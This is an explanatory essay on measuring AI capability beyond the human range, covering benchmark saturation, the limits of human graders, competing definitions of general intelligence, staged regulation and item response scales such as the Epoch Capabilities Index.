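# Measuring AI capability above the human range and finding which superhuman abilities are dangerous

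## Why tests built around people stop working, and what has to replace them

An AI capability test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers, governments and independent testers use these tests to compare systems and, increasingly, to decide whether a system is safe to release. Capability here means what a system can do when its operators set it up well and it tries, which may differ from what it does in ordinary use.

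Nearly all tests of AI capability depend on people to write the questions, supply the answers, and do the same tasks so that their performance can be compared with the system's. These tests work while a system's performance is within the human range, the span from the weakest to the best human on a task. They start to fail once a system is superhuman, meaning better than the best human experts on a stated task under stated conditions. They would fail on almost all cognitive tasks for a superintelligence, a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all such tasks.

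### How a test works, and how it fills up

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which appeared in 2020, is a typical benchmark. It consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. A computer checks the model's answers against stored ones, and the score is the percentage right. Random guessing yields 25%. To interpret a score, testers compare it with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task.

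In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports the scores that followed. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Scores then stopped rising. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, and AI companies stopped reporting the score.

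Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a saturation index. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a test by the standard error of that gap, roughly the amount the gap would vary by chance, to get a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 0 when the top systems clearly differ and close to 1 when the test can't distinguish them. For example, if a test has 10,000 questions and the best system scores 92%, the index is about 0.94 (very high saturation) when the fifth system scores 91%, and about 0.41 when it scores 88%.

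By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. But the count depends heavily on how chance error is estimated. To stop the largest tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues estimate it as if a test had only the square root of its real number of questions. If all 10,000 questions counted in the example above, the one-point gap would be convincing and the index would fall below 0.01. When they used the real number of questions across their own data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

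Saturation is also different from reaching human level. Akhtar and colleagues point out that a test can still distinguish between systems after they pass the human baseline. Whether it does depends on how much room its scale has above the best human performance. Most tests have very little, because somebody had to know the answers.

Writing harder questions worked for a while. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts tried one another's questions to check whether, for example, a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. GPQA lasted about two years, according to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. Humanity's Last Exam followed in early 2025. Its questions came from specialists around the world, and each had to have a single, unambiguous answer that reviewers could verify, according to Texas A&M University (2026). The best system scored 13.4% at release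 and, according to Lee, 44.7% about fourteen months later.

Because the exam requires verifiable answers, its hardest possible question is one that a leading specialist can only just answer. The exam draws on hundreds of specialists, so it covers more than any one person knows. A perfect score would therefore show superhuman breadth, but it wouldn't show whether the system was a better chemist than the best human chemist.

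Longer tasks extend a test's range somewhat, but they are expensive. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks, so a single baseline for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many suitable people would have to leave their jobs to provide it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR staff member wrote in a personal capacity, estimates that two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost a million dollars. (That implies paying specialists about $300 an hour, six times METR's minimum, so the actual cost may be lower.) Time may be a worse problem than money, since a test that takes many months to build can saturate before it is finished. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,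 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), states in its full title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### When the marker knows less than the candidate

Even if testers had unlimited money and could make the questions as hard as they liked, somebody would still have to mark the answers. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, the AI risk researcher David Manheim uses chess to work through this problem.

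An evaluator in 1970 who wanted to track the progress of chess programs could have asked grandmasters to grade their moves, then counted how often each program found the best move or at least avoided a blunder. This would have worked for decades. Programs like Mac Hack VI played decently but were weaker than the grandmasters, so a move that a grandmaster disliked was usually bad, and the grades would have ranked the programs about right. By the late 1990s, around the time IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the grades would have become less reliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Ten years later, engines were better than the best human, and a low grade could have meant either that a move was poor or that it was too deep for the grader to follow.

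Chess engines can be measured above the human level because the rules settle who has won, whatever anyone thinks of the moves. Engines can therefore play one another and receive ratings based on the results. Manheim credits these games with showing that engines were not wildly better than the top grandmasters for about a decade after Deep Blue, and only then pulled far ahead. Human graders could not have produced this finding, because a grandmaster who keeps losing can't necessarily tell a slightly stronger opponent from an overwhelmingly stronger one.

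Medical diagnosis has no such contest. Testers usually score a diagnostic system against scans that experts have already labelled. Suppose radiologists have marked 100 scans in a collection as showing cancer. One system flags exactly those 100. Another flags the same 100 and ten more, in which a tumour is present but no doctor can see it. The first system gets a perfect score. The second detects more cancers but scores lower, because the test treats the radiologists' labels as correct, even where they missed a tumour, and counts the ten extra scans as false alarms.

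In principle, the error can be corrected if the ten patients develop visible cancer a year later and somebody goes back to check, though Manheim doubts that anyone would. Advice about treatment is harder to check. If a system correctly recommends a drug that every textbook advises against for a particular patient, the doctors will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked. A clinical trial could settle the matter, but an ethics board would first have to approve a treatment that its own experts believe is harmful.

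Manheim's driving example shows that even a good outcome measure can have a low ceiling. Self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, and accidents are easy to count. But the cars keep to the speed limit, so we can't tell from their accident record whether they would stay safer than people at far higher speeds.

Manheim concludes from cases like these that in most domains we won't know when systems become superhuman. That seems too strong as a general rule. Our ability to tell depends on whether something other than expert opinion can settle who was right, such as the rules of a game, a crash count, a tumour that grows or a proof that a computer can check. Manheim himself makes an exception for mathematics, where he expects people to notice when a system can rigorously prove things that humans can't.

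### Where systems already exceed the best people

*The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 AI was better at mathematics than students and worse than professors. In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In theoretical computer science, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues,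 2026) lists candidate refutations, produced with AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. It also lists a proposed proof, formalised in Lean, of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

AI systems now exceed the best people in parts of mathematics and computer science. The Riemann proof alone is slightly weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had circulated a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months earlier, and others are still working through it. The pace of the results is stronger evidence, since no mathematician has ever settled open problems that quickly.

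A system can exceed people through speed alone, through numbers, or by doing work of a quality they cannot reach. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds, and that more computing power can make a system's internal processing faster too. An AI system can also be copied along with everything in its memory, so once one copy has learned a job, the number of trained copies is limited only by the hardware available to run them. A chess engine's advantage is in quality, because it finds better moves than a grandmaster would choose.

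Most tests measure the quality of a system's work. An untimed exam gives the same mark to a system that needs a week and one that needs a minute, and a test of one copy doesn't show what ten thousand copies could do together. A system with unremarkable scores might therefore get more done than a research institute. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* argues that superintelligence has arrived because roughly human-level language and reasoning are now combined with a computer's memory and speed, and no human can read an entire scientific literature in minutes. It has not arrived by the stricter definition above, which requires superiority on virtually all tasks. The three advantages are also hard to tell apart, since some of what looks like better thinking may be a very large amount of thinking. Alpöge's proof, for example, fills 17 million lines, likely more Lean code than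 humans have ever written, and according to Mint, his work with AI produced over 250,000 pages.

### Why the same system can be brilliant and poor

Ability is uneven even within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's AI agents completed different parts of an AI researcher's job on their own: 79% of the time for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In spring 2026, a team at Epoch AI laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in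 which step of the manual each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%.

Training partly explains this unevenness. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to show, as in choosing a research direction. AI also inherits some strengths from computers, which had superhuman memory and arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation. Human abilities are uneven too. Noahpinion points out that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and that nobody takes this as proof that humans lack intelligence.

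Tasks that are easy to check are easy both to train on and to test, which is a problem for anyone measuring capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy writer Ramez Naam argues that this selection makes systems look more capable than they are, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show them doing much worse on messy real work than benchmarks suggest. He is probably right about the direction of the bias, but it could one day reverse for the reason Manheim gives. If a system became superhuman at judgement, human raters would struggle to recognise it. That is unlikely to explain METR's result, because spotting a useless evaluation is much easier than ranking two excellent ones.

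### What a replacement needs, and what it is for

A test that works above the human range needs a scale that continues past the best human performance and a grading method that doesn't require the grader to know more than the system being tested. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes classic benchmarks as short, text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do better than AI. It recommends giving up at least one of those properties. Without the requirement that human experts can do the tasks better, tests can use unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, or optimisation tasks, such as making numerical software run faster, where scores can go beyond the best human result. Other researchers still measure AI against people, using the hours of skilled work or the size of the team that a system can match. Systems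 can also compete against each other, and statistical models can place results from many tests on one scale.

Such measurements can be used in a staged regime, where permission to build or use AI changes in steps, each tied to a capability level or to a proof of safety. Safeguards or limits get stricter as capability rises, and good evidence of safety can loosen them. AI companies already apply small versions of this to themselves. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic has set at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

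A line like that is useful only if measurements can show whether it has been crossed. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which includes values on both sides of the line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot narrow the range themselves.

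Saturation is a particular problem for regulators, who need an upper bound on a system's abilities before they can approve it, but a perfect score establishes only a lower bound. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, Claude Opus 4.6 has already maxed out the tests Anthropic had used to rule out a higher risk level for earlier models. The company fell back on asking 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said no.

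Whoever runs a staged regime needs to know how capable a system is overall and which of its abilities could do great harm. Overall capability matters because skill may carry over to fields that nobody thought to test. How far it carries over is disputed. Understanding AI quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but then raises the possibility that such ability barely extends beyond mathematics and code, so that a system could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Dangerous abilities need to be measured separately because an average can hide them. A system that is middling overall could still be better than any human at breaking into computers.

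## Deciding what "general" is to mean

Even when a test doesn't depend on human graders, someone has to decide what its score means. Researchers have tried to define general capability as a common factor behind many test results, as success across all possible environments, as speed of learning, and as a match with an educated adult. All of these definitions can produce sensible scores for systems within the human range. It is harder to say whether the scores would still mean something for a system with no human equal to compare it with.

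### A common factor in test scores

In the early twentieth century, the English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a general factor, g, that contributes to every mental ability. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, notes that some psychologists define intelligence as g.

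Factor analysis, the method for extracting g, starts from the correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together in exact proportion. For example, vocabulary and arithmetic might correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and shape puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and shape puzzles at 0.56. A single hidden factor could produce all three correlations. Each test would have a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests would equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for shape puzzles fit exactly, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

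A close fit with three tests is weak evidence, because three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a close fit is stronger evidence. Psychologists then estimate a person's g from a weighted sum of the scores, giving more weight to tests with high loadings.

The factor describes how scores vary within a particular group, and another group may have a different factor or none. Engineers can write one program that continues number sequences and another that solves verbal analogies. Across a collection of such programs, skill at one task wouldn't help predict skill at the other. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that using an IQ test means assuming that the person taking it isn't a bundle of special-purpose routines. A computer could be such a bundle and get a respectable IQ score while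 being nearly useless at anything else.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, compares g with physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, marathons, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and factor analysis would produce a physical g. A high physical g would not imply that a person could cope on the surface of Venus, because the tests cover only things that human bodies can do. Intelligence tests likewise contain only tasks that humans can perform.

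IQ units are also a problem because an IQ score is a rank within a population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores above 145, and fewer than one person alive should score above roughly 195. An IQ of 300 therefore doesn't correspond to any rank among living people. Human g also depends on comparisons between people. The method used to find it might still work if researchers apply it to the scores of AI systems instead, but then they have to show that the systems share a common factor.

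### Success in every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that didn't mention people at all. After collecting dozens of earlier definitions, they settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated laboratory. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance.

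K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more. Environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but we consider 10 the intelligent answer. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well in simple environments, so it scores higher under this weighting.

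A small example shows how the sum works. In a game adapted from *Universal Intelligence*, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and earns a total of 1 if every guess is right. Suppose there are only three versions of the game, with made-up program lengths. One player always guesses one head, another always guesses two, and a third learns any simple pattern and otherwise guesses one. The table ignores the few rounds that learning takes.

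| Version of the game | K | Weight | Always guesses one | Always guesses two | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both coins always land heads | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both coins are fair | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Number of heads cycles 0, 1, 2 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.07** | **0.29** | **0.34** |

The learner comes first, as it should. But the program lengths depend on the reference machine, which is the programming language we use. In a language with a built-in command for tossing fair coins, the fair game might need only 1 bit and each rigged game 5. The totals would then be 0.26, 0.17 and 0.31. The learner would still be first, but the other two players would swap places.

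Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed size, so the two lengths never differ by more than a constant. Theorists often treat the dependence on the choice of language as harmless for this reason, but a constant of 100 bits could change a weight in a practical score by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

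Nobody can compute the score exactly, either. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K is uncomputable. To know that a program is the shortest for its job, we would have to know what every shorter program does, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a given program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure that also accounts for running time. A few researchers have built tests like this.

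Still, the scale has a maximum, the score of AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation it updates those probabilities, then picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Some agents do better in particular environments, but none has a higher weighted average across all of them. AIXI is uncomputable, so real systems can only approach it. Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI is a learning algorithm. The fair comparison is therefore with a model's architecture and training method, because a trained model has already learned from a great deal of data.

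The Legg-Hutter measure doesn't depend on comparison with humans, and its range covers any superintelligence we could build. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, call it infeasible because no system with finite resources can be good at everything computable. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. This is a fair objection to the measure as an engineering goal but a weaker one to it as a scale, because a scale can work without any system reaching the top, and Legg and Hutter don't weight all problems equally.

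Legg and Hutter's choice of weights is harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. The weights also raise a practical worry, because a realistic simulation of a virology laboratory might take millions of bits to describe and so have practically no weight, while coin games would count for a lot. As a partial remedy, Legg and Hutter suggest measuring program length given some body of background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. This would shorten the descriptions of realistic tasks and so raise their weight, but somebody would have to choose the background knowledge.

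### Speed of learning

Chollet, then at Google, argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure. Developers can raise a system's skill at any particular task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. In principle, an enormous lookup table that stored a good response to every situation in a video game could play it superbly without being able to play any other. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

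Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. His formula averages over a chosen range of tasks. For each task, it divides the difficulty of generalising (how far the test situations differ from those the system has met) by the information the system started with plus the information it gained from practice. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 hours of practice and the other after 2,000, the faster learner is more intelligent.

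This ratio doesn't require a human, and Chollet sees no reason why human efficiency should be the upper limit. But he takes the range of tasks from people, because he thinks that we can only measure intelligence relative to some set of tasks and that human tasks are the only set we currently know how to approach. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. His own test, ARC, depends more on comparison with humans than his definition does, because its puzzles assume only the knowledge he believes people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

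Goldfeder and colleagues also prefer speed of adaptation, but they include important tasks that people can't do. They consider even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, bad at chess by any non-human standard, since it is now fairly easy to write a program that beats him.

A measure of learning efficiency can miss dangerous abilities, because harm comes from the skills a system has, however inefficiently it learned them. A model that needed ten thousand times as much reading as a student to master virology would score poorly on Chollet's measure but could still be dangerous. Learning speed is more useful for anticipating later dangers, since a fast learner could pick up a skill after its release that it lacked when it was tested.

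### Scales that end with people

Other definitions are based only on human ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis. The list has ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

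GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities were more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that an average over ordinary benchmarks would easily hide.

Each ability has a maximum score. Full marks for mathematics, worth 10% of the total, require about as much as an educated adult might know, up to calculus. GPT-5 reached that in 2025, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, because they set out to define human-level AI and excluded the combined expertise of all educated people. We can use their scale to check that a system has no large gaps compared with an adult, but not to measure improvement after it reaches 100%.

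*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance and on whether they are narrow or general. An "Emerging" system is at least equal to an unskilled person. A "Competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system is better than everyone. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow, and a superhuman general system would be a superintelligence.

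These levels are based on percentiles of human performance. They have one step above the human range, and that step has no upper limit. A system that narrowly beats the best person gets the same label as one that beats all of humanity working together. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to outperform large groups of experts.

The boundary of "general" is also vague. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people don't succeed at everything. They also want a benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels of it, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026)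 builds on the levels with a more detailed list of abilities to test, but again takes the list from human cognition.

### Whether there should be one number

All these proposals produce a single number except the levels, which still rank every general system on one scale. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that any such number must be an arbitrary choice. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are countless goals and environments, and no neutral way to sort them into types or decide how much each should count. One reasonable model might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable model might give it a very different one.

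Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant" systems that are far above people at some things and far below them at others. They call this pattern strange intelligence and expect it to last, because AI systems have a different architecture from brains and reach similar results by different means. For example, an image classifier that reliably recognises objects may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack intelligence. On this view, the mistakes don't prove that the system understands nothing, though critics often treat them as proof. By the same reasoning, a brilliant result on one kind of task doesn't show that a system is capable in general.

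Schneider therefore warns that if we expect AI to become like us before it becomes superintelligent, we may be caught off guard, because a savant system could skip the human-like stage. In a staged regime, a rule that takes effect only when a system beats people at virtually everything might never apply to a system that is superhuman at a few dangerous things.

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose scoring models on breadth instead of intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on ARC weren't necessarily the ones users preferred, or the ones that did better at practical tasks such as extracting information from text. They define breadth as a model's expected performance on a task drawn at random from a stated collection. This definition doesn't assume a hidden trait behind the scores or require a permanent list of core tasks.

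An average alone can mislead. Suppose two models each solve half of a large set of tasks. One solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing above it, while the other succeeds half the time at every level. If we know how hard a new task is, we can predict whether the first model will solve it, but the second could fail at something trivial. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty, calculate how widely the successes are spread, and define generality as 1 divided by that spread. By this measure, the first model is twice as general as the second.

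But their formula is flawed as a measure of very capable systems. If a model never fails below a certain difficulty and always fails above it, doubling that difficulty makes the spread about 2.8 times as large, so the stronger model appears much less general. The formula can be used to compare models of similar ability, but a superintelligence would score lower because it solves hard problems. The plot itself is more useful than the number they derive from it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection also applies to breadth, because somebody still has to choose the tasks and how often each kind appears.

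The best reply to the objection is that a rough ordering can be useful without being the only correct one. Fitness is a loose composite too, but a doctor can still judge one patient fitter than another and predict which will climb the stairs more easily. In the coin game, changing the language reversed the order of the two players who never learned, but the learner came first both times because it did at least as well as the others in every version. When one system is at least as good as another at everything, no choice of weights can reverse their order. Genewein and colleagues rely on a rough ordering too. They use the Legg-Hutter score, without calculating it, to justify thinking of intelligence as a continuum on which the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is large enough that its exact boundaries don't matter much.

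The strength of this reply depends on how closely different abilities are correlated across AI systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale discards a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If they are strong, less is lost, and a total score can predict how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tried. Researchers can check this by fitting a scale to some tests and using it to predict the results of others. A scale that keeps passing this check is worth using, even if philosophers could construct another one. It may stop passing when a new kind of system appears, so researchers have to keep checking.

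### What a regulator needs

A regulator needs to know how much depends on the definition of general intelligence, even if it doesn't settle what intelligence is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025 against five families of definition, the claim held only under the one based on task performance. It failed under the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues, under a definition based on an adult's cognitive profile, and under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. A definition based on economic work gave no clear answer. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, but the disagreement is easy to see from the definitions themselves. A law that took effect when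 a company "achieves AGI" would leave room for years of argument about whether it had.

Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what working conditions, and a developer that fills in those details can largely decide whether a system qualifies.

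For a staged regime, the most workable meaning of general capability is breadth, meaning how well a system performs across a wide, published and regularly renewed collection of tasks, scored so that results can keep rising past the best human's. The regulator should fix each task's weight in the total score before it sees the results, and should also calculate the total under several other reasonable weightings. If a new system scores higher than an old one under all of them, the ranking is reliable. If the ranking changes with the weighting, the two systems have different strengths, and the regulator should look at the separate scores before relaxing any safeguard.

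The regulator should keep those separate scores in any case. Morris and colleagues note that the order in which a system acquires its skills can matter for safety, for example if it masters chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning, and a total can't show that order. A large rise in the total can still indicate that the regulator's earlier findings are out of date, including those about dangerous skills that the previous system didn't have.

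## Putting many test results on one open-ended scale

When a collection of tests is regularly renewed, the oldest and newest systems in it share almost no useful scores, because old models get nothing right on the newest tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Education researchers had the same problem with students who had sat different exams, and handled it with item response models, statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions on one common scale.

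### How overlapping tests become one scale

The usual formula gives the chance P that a test taker gets a question right:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. It approaches 100% as ability rises but never reaches it, so the formula puts no upper limit on θ. Researchers can also treat a whole benchmark as one question, with the percentage score as P.

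Suppose two systems have abilities of 3 and 5, and every slope is 1. On a test with difficulty 0 they score 95% and 99%, a difference that is hard to tell from chance variation. On a test with difficulty 2 they score 73% and 95%, which shows the same gap in ability clearly.

In practice the scores are known and the abilities are not, so researchers run the formula backwards. In this made-up example, neither system has taken all three tests:

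| | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 73% | 12% | not taken |
| Newer system | not taken | 88% | 27% |

With slopes of 1, a score of 73% means the older system is one unit above the easy test, and 12% means it is two units below the middle one. The middle test is therefore three units harder than the easy test. By the same arithmetic, the newer system is two units above the middle test and one below the hard test. If we place the easy test at 0, the older system is at 1, the middle test at 3, the newer system at 5 and the hard test at 6. We can predict that the newer system would score over 99% on the easy test and the older one under 1% on the hard test, though neither system has been given that test.

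The chain depends on the middle test. If the older system's true score there were 6% and not 12%, everything from the middle test upwards would move up by about three quarters of a unit. Errors matter most when scores are close to 0% or 100%. The difference between 50% and 51% is 0.04 units, while the difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7. Linking two tests well therefore requires systems that score in the middle range on both the old test and the new one.

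### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses a method that Ho and colleagues developed with researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The team had 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four in five were missing. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests and others from outside sources, where test conditions often differed from model to model.

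To fit the scale, a computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The method uses no information about release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in capability over time that Ho and colleagues found was not assumed in the fit.

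The scores don't determine where the scale's zero is or how big its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the gaps between them stay the same. Doubling the gaps and halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

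The index also uses a newer fitting method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI calculated these values from data it accessed on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
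| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Three other models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 161 and 162. Their intervals overlap almost completely with Claude Fable 5's, so the index can't show which of the four was best, though it easily separates all four from GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the scale predicts results that were not used to build it. They chose METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. They used about 60% of the models to relate capability scores to time horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark among the 18 with enough data to compare.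 This is decent evidence for some common factor across language models, though METR's tasks are mostly software work and many of the benchmarks also lean toward software.

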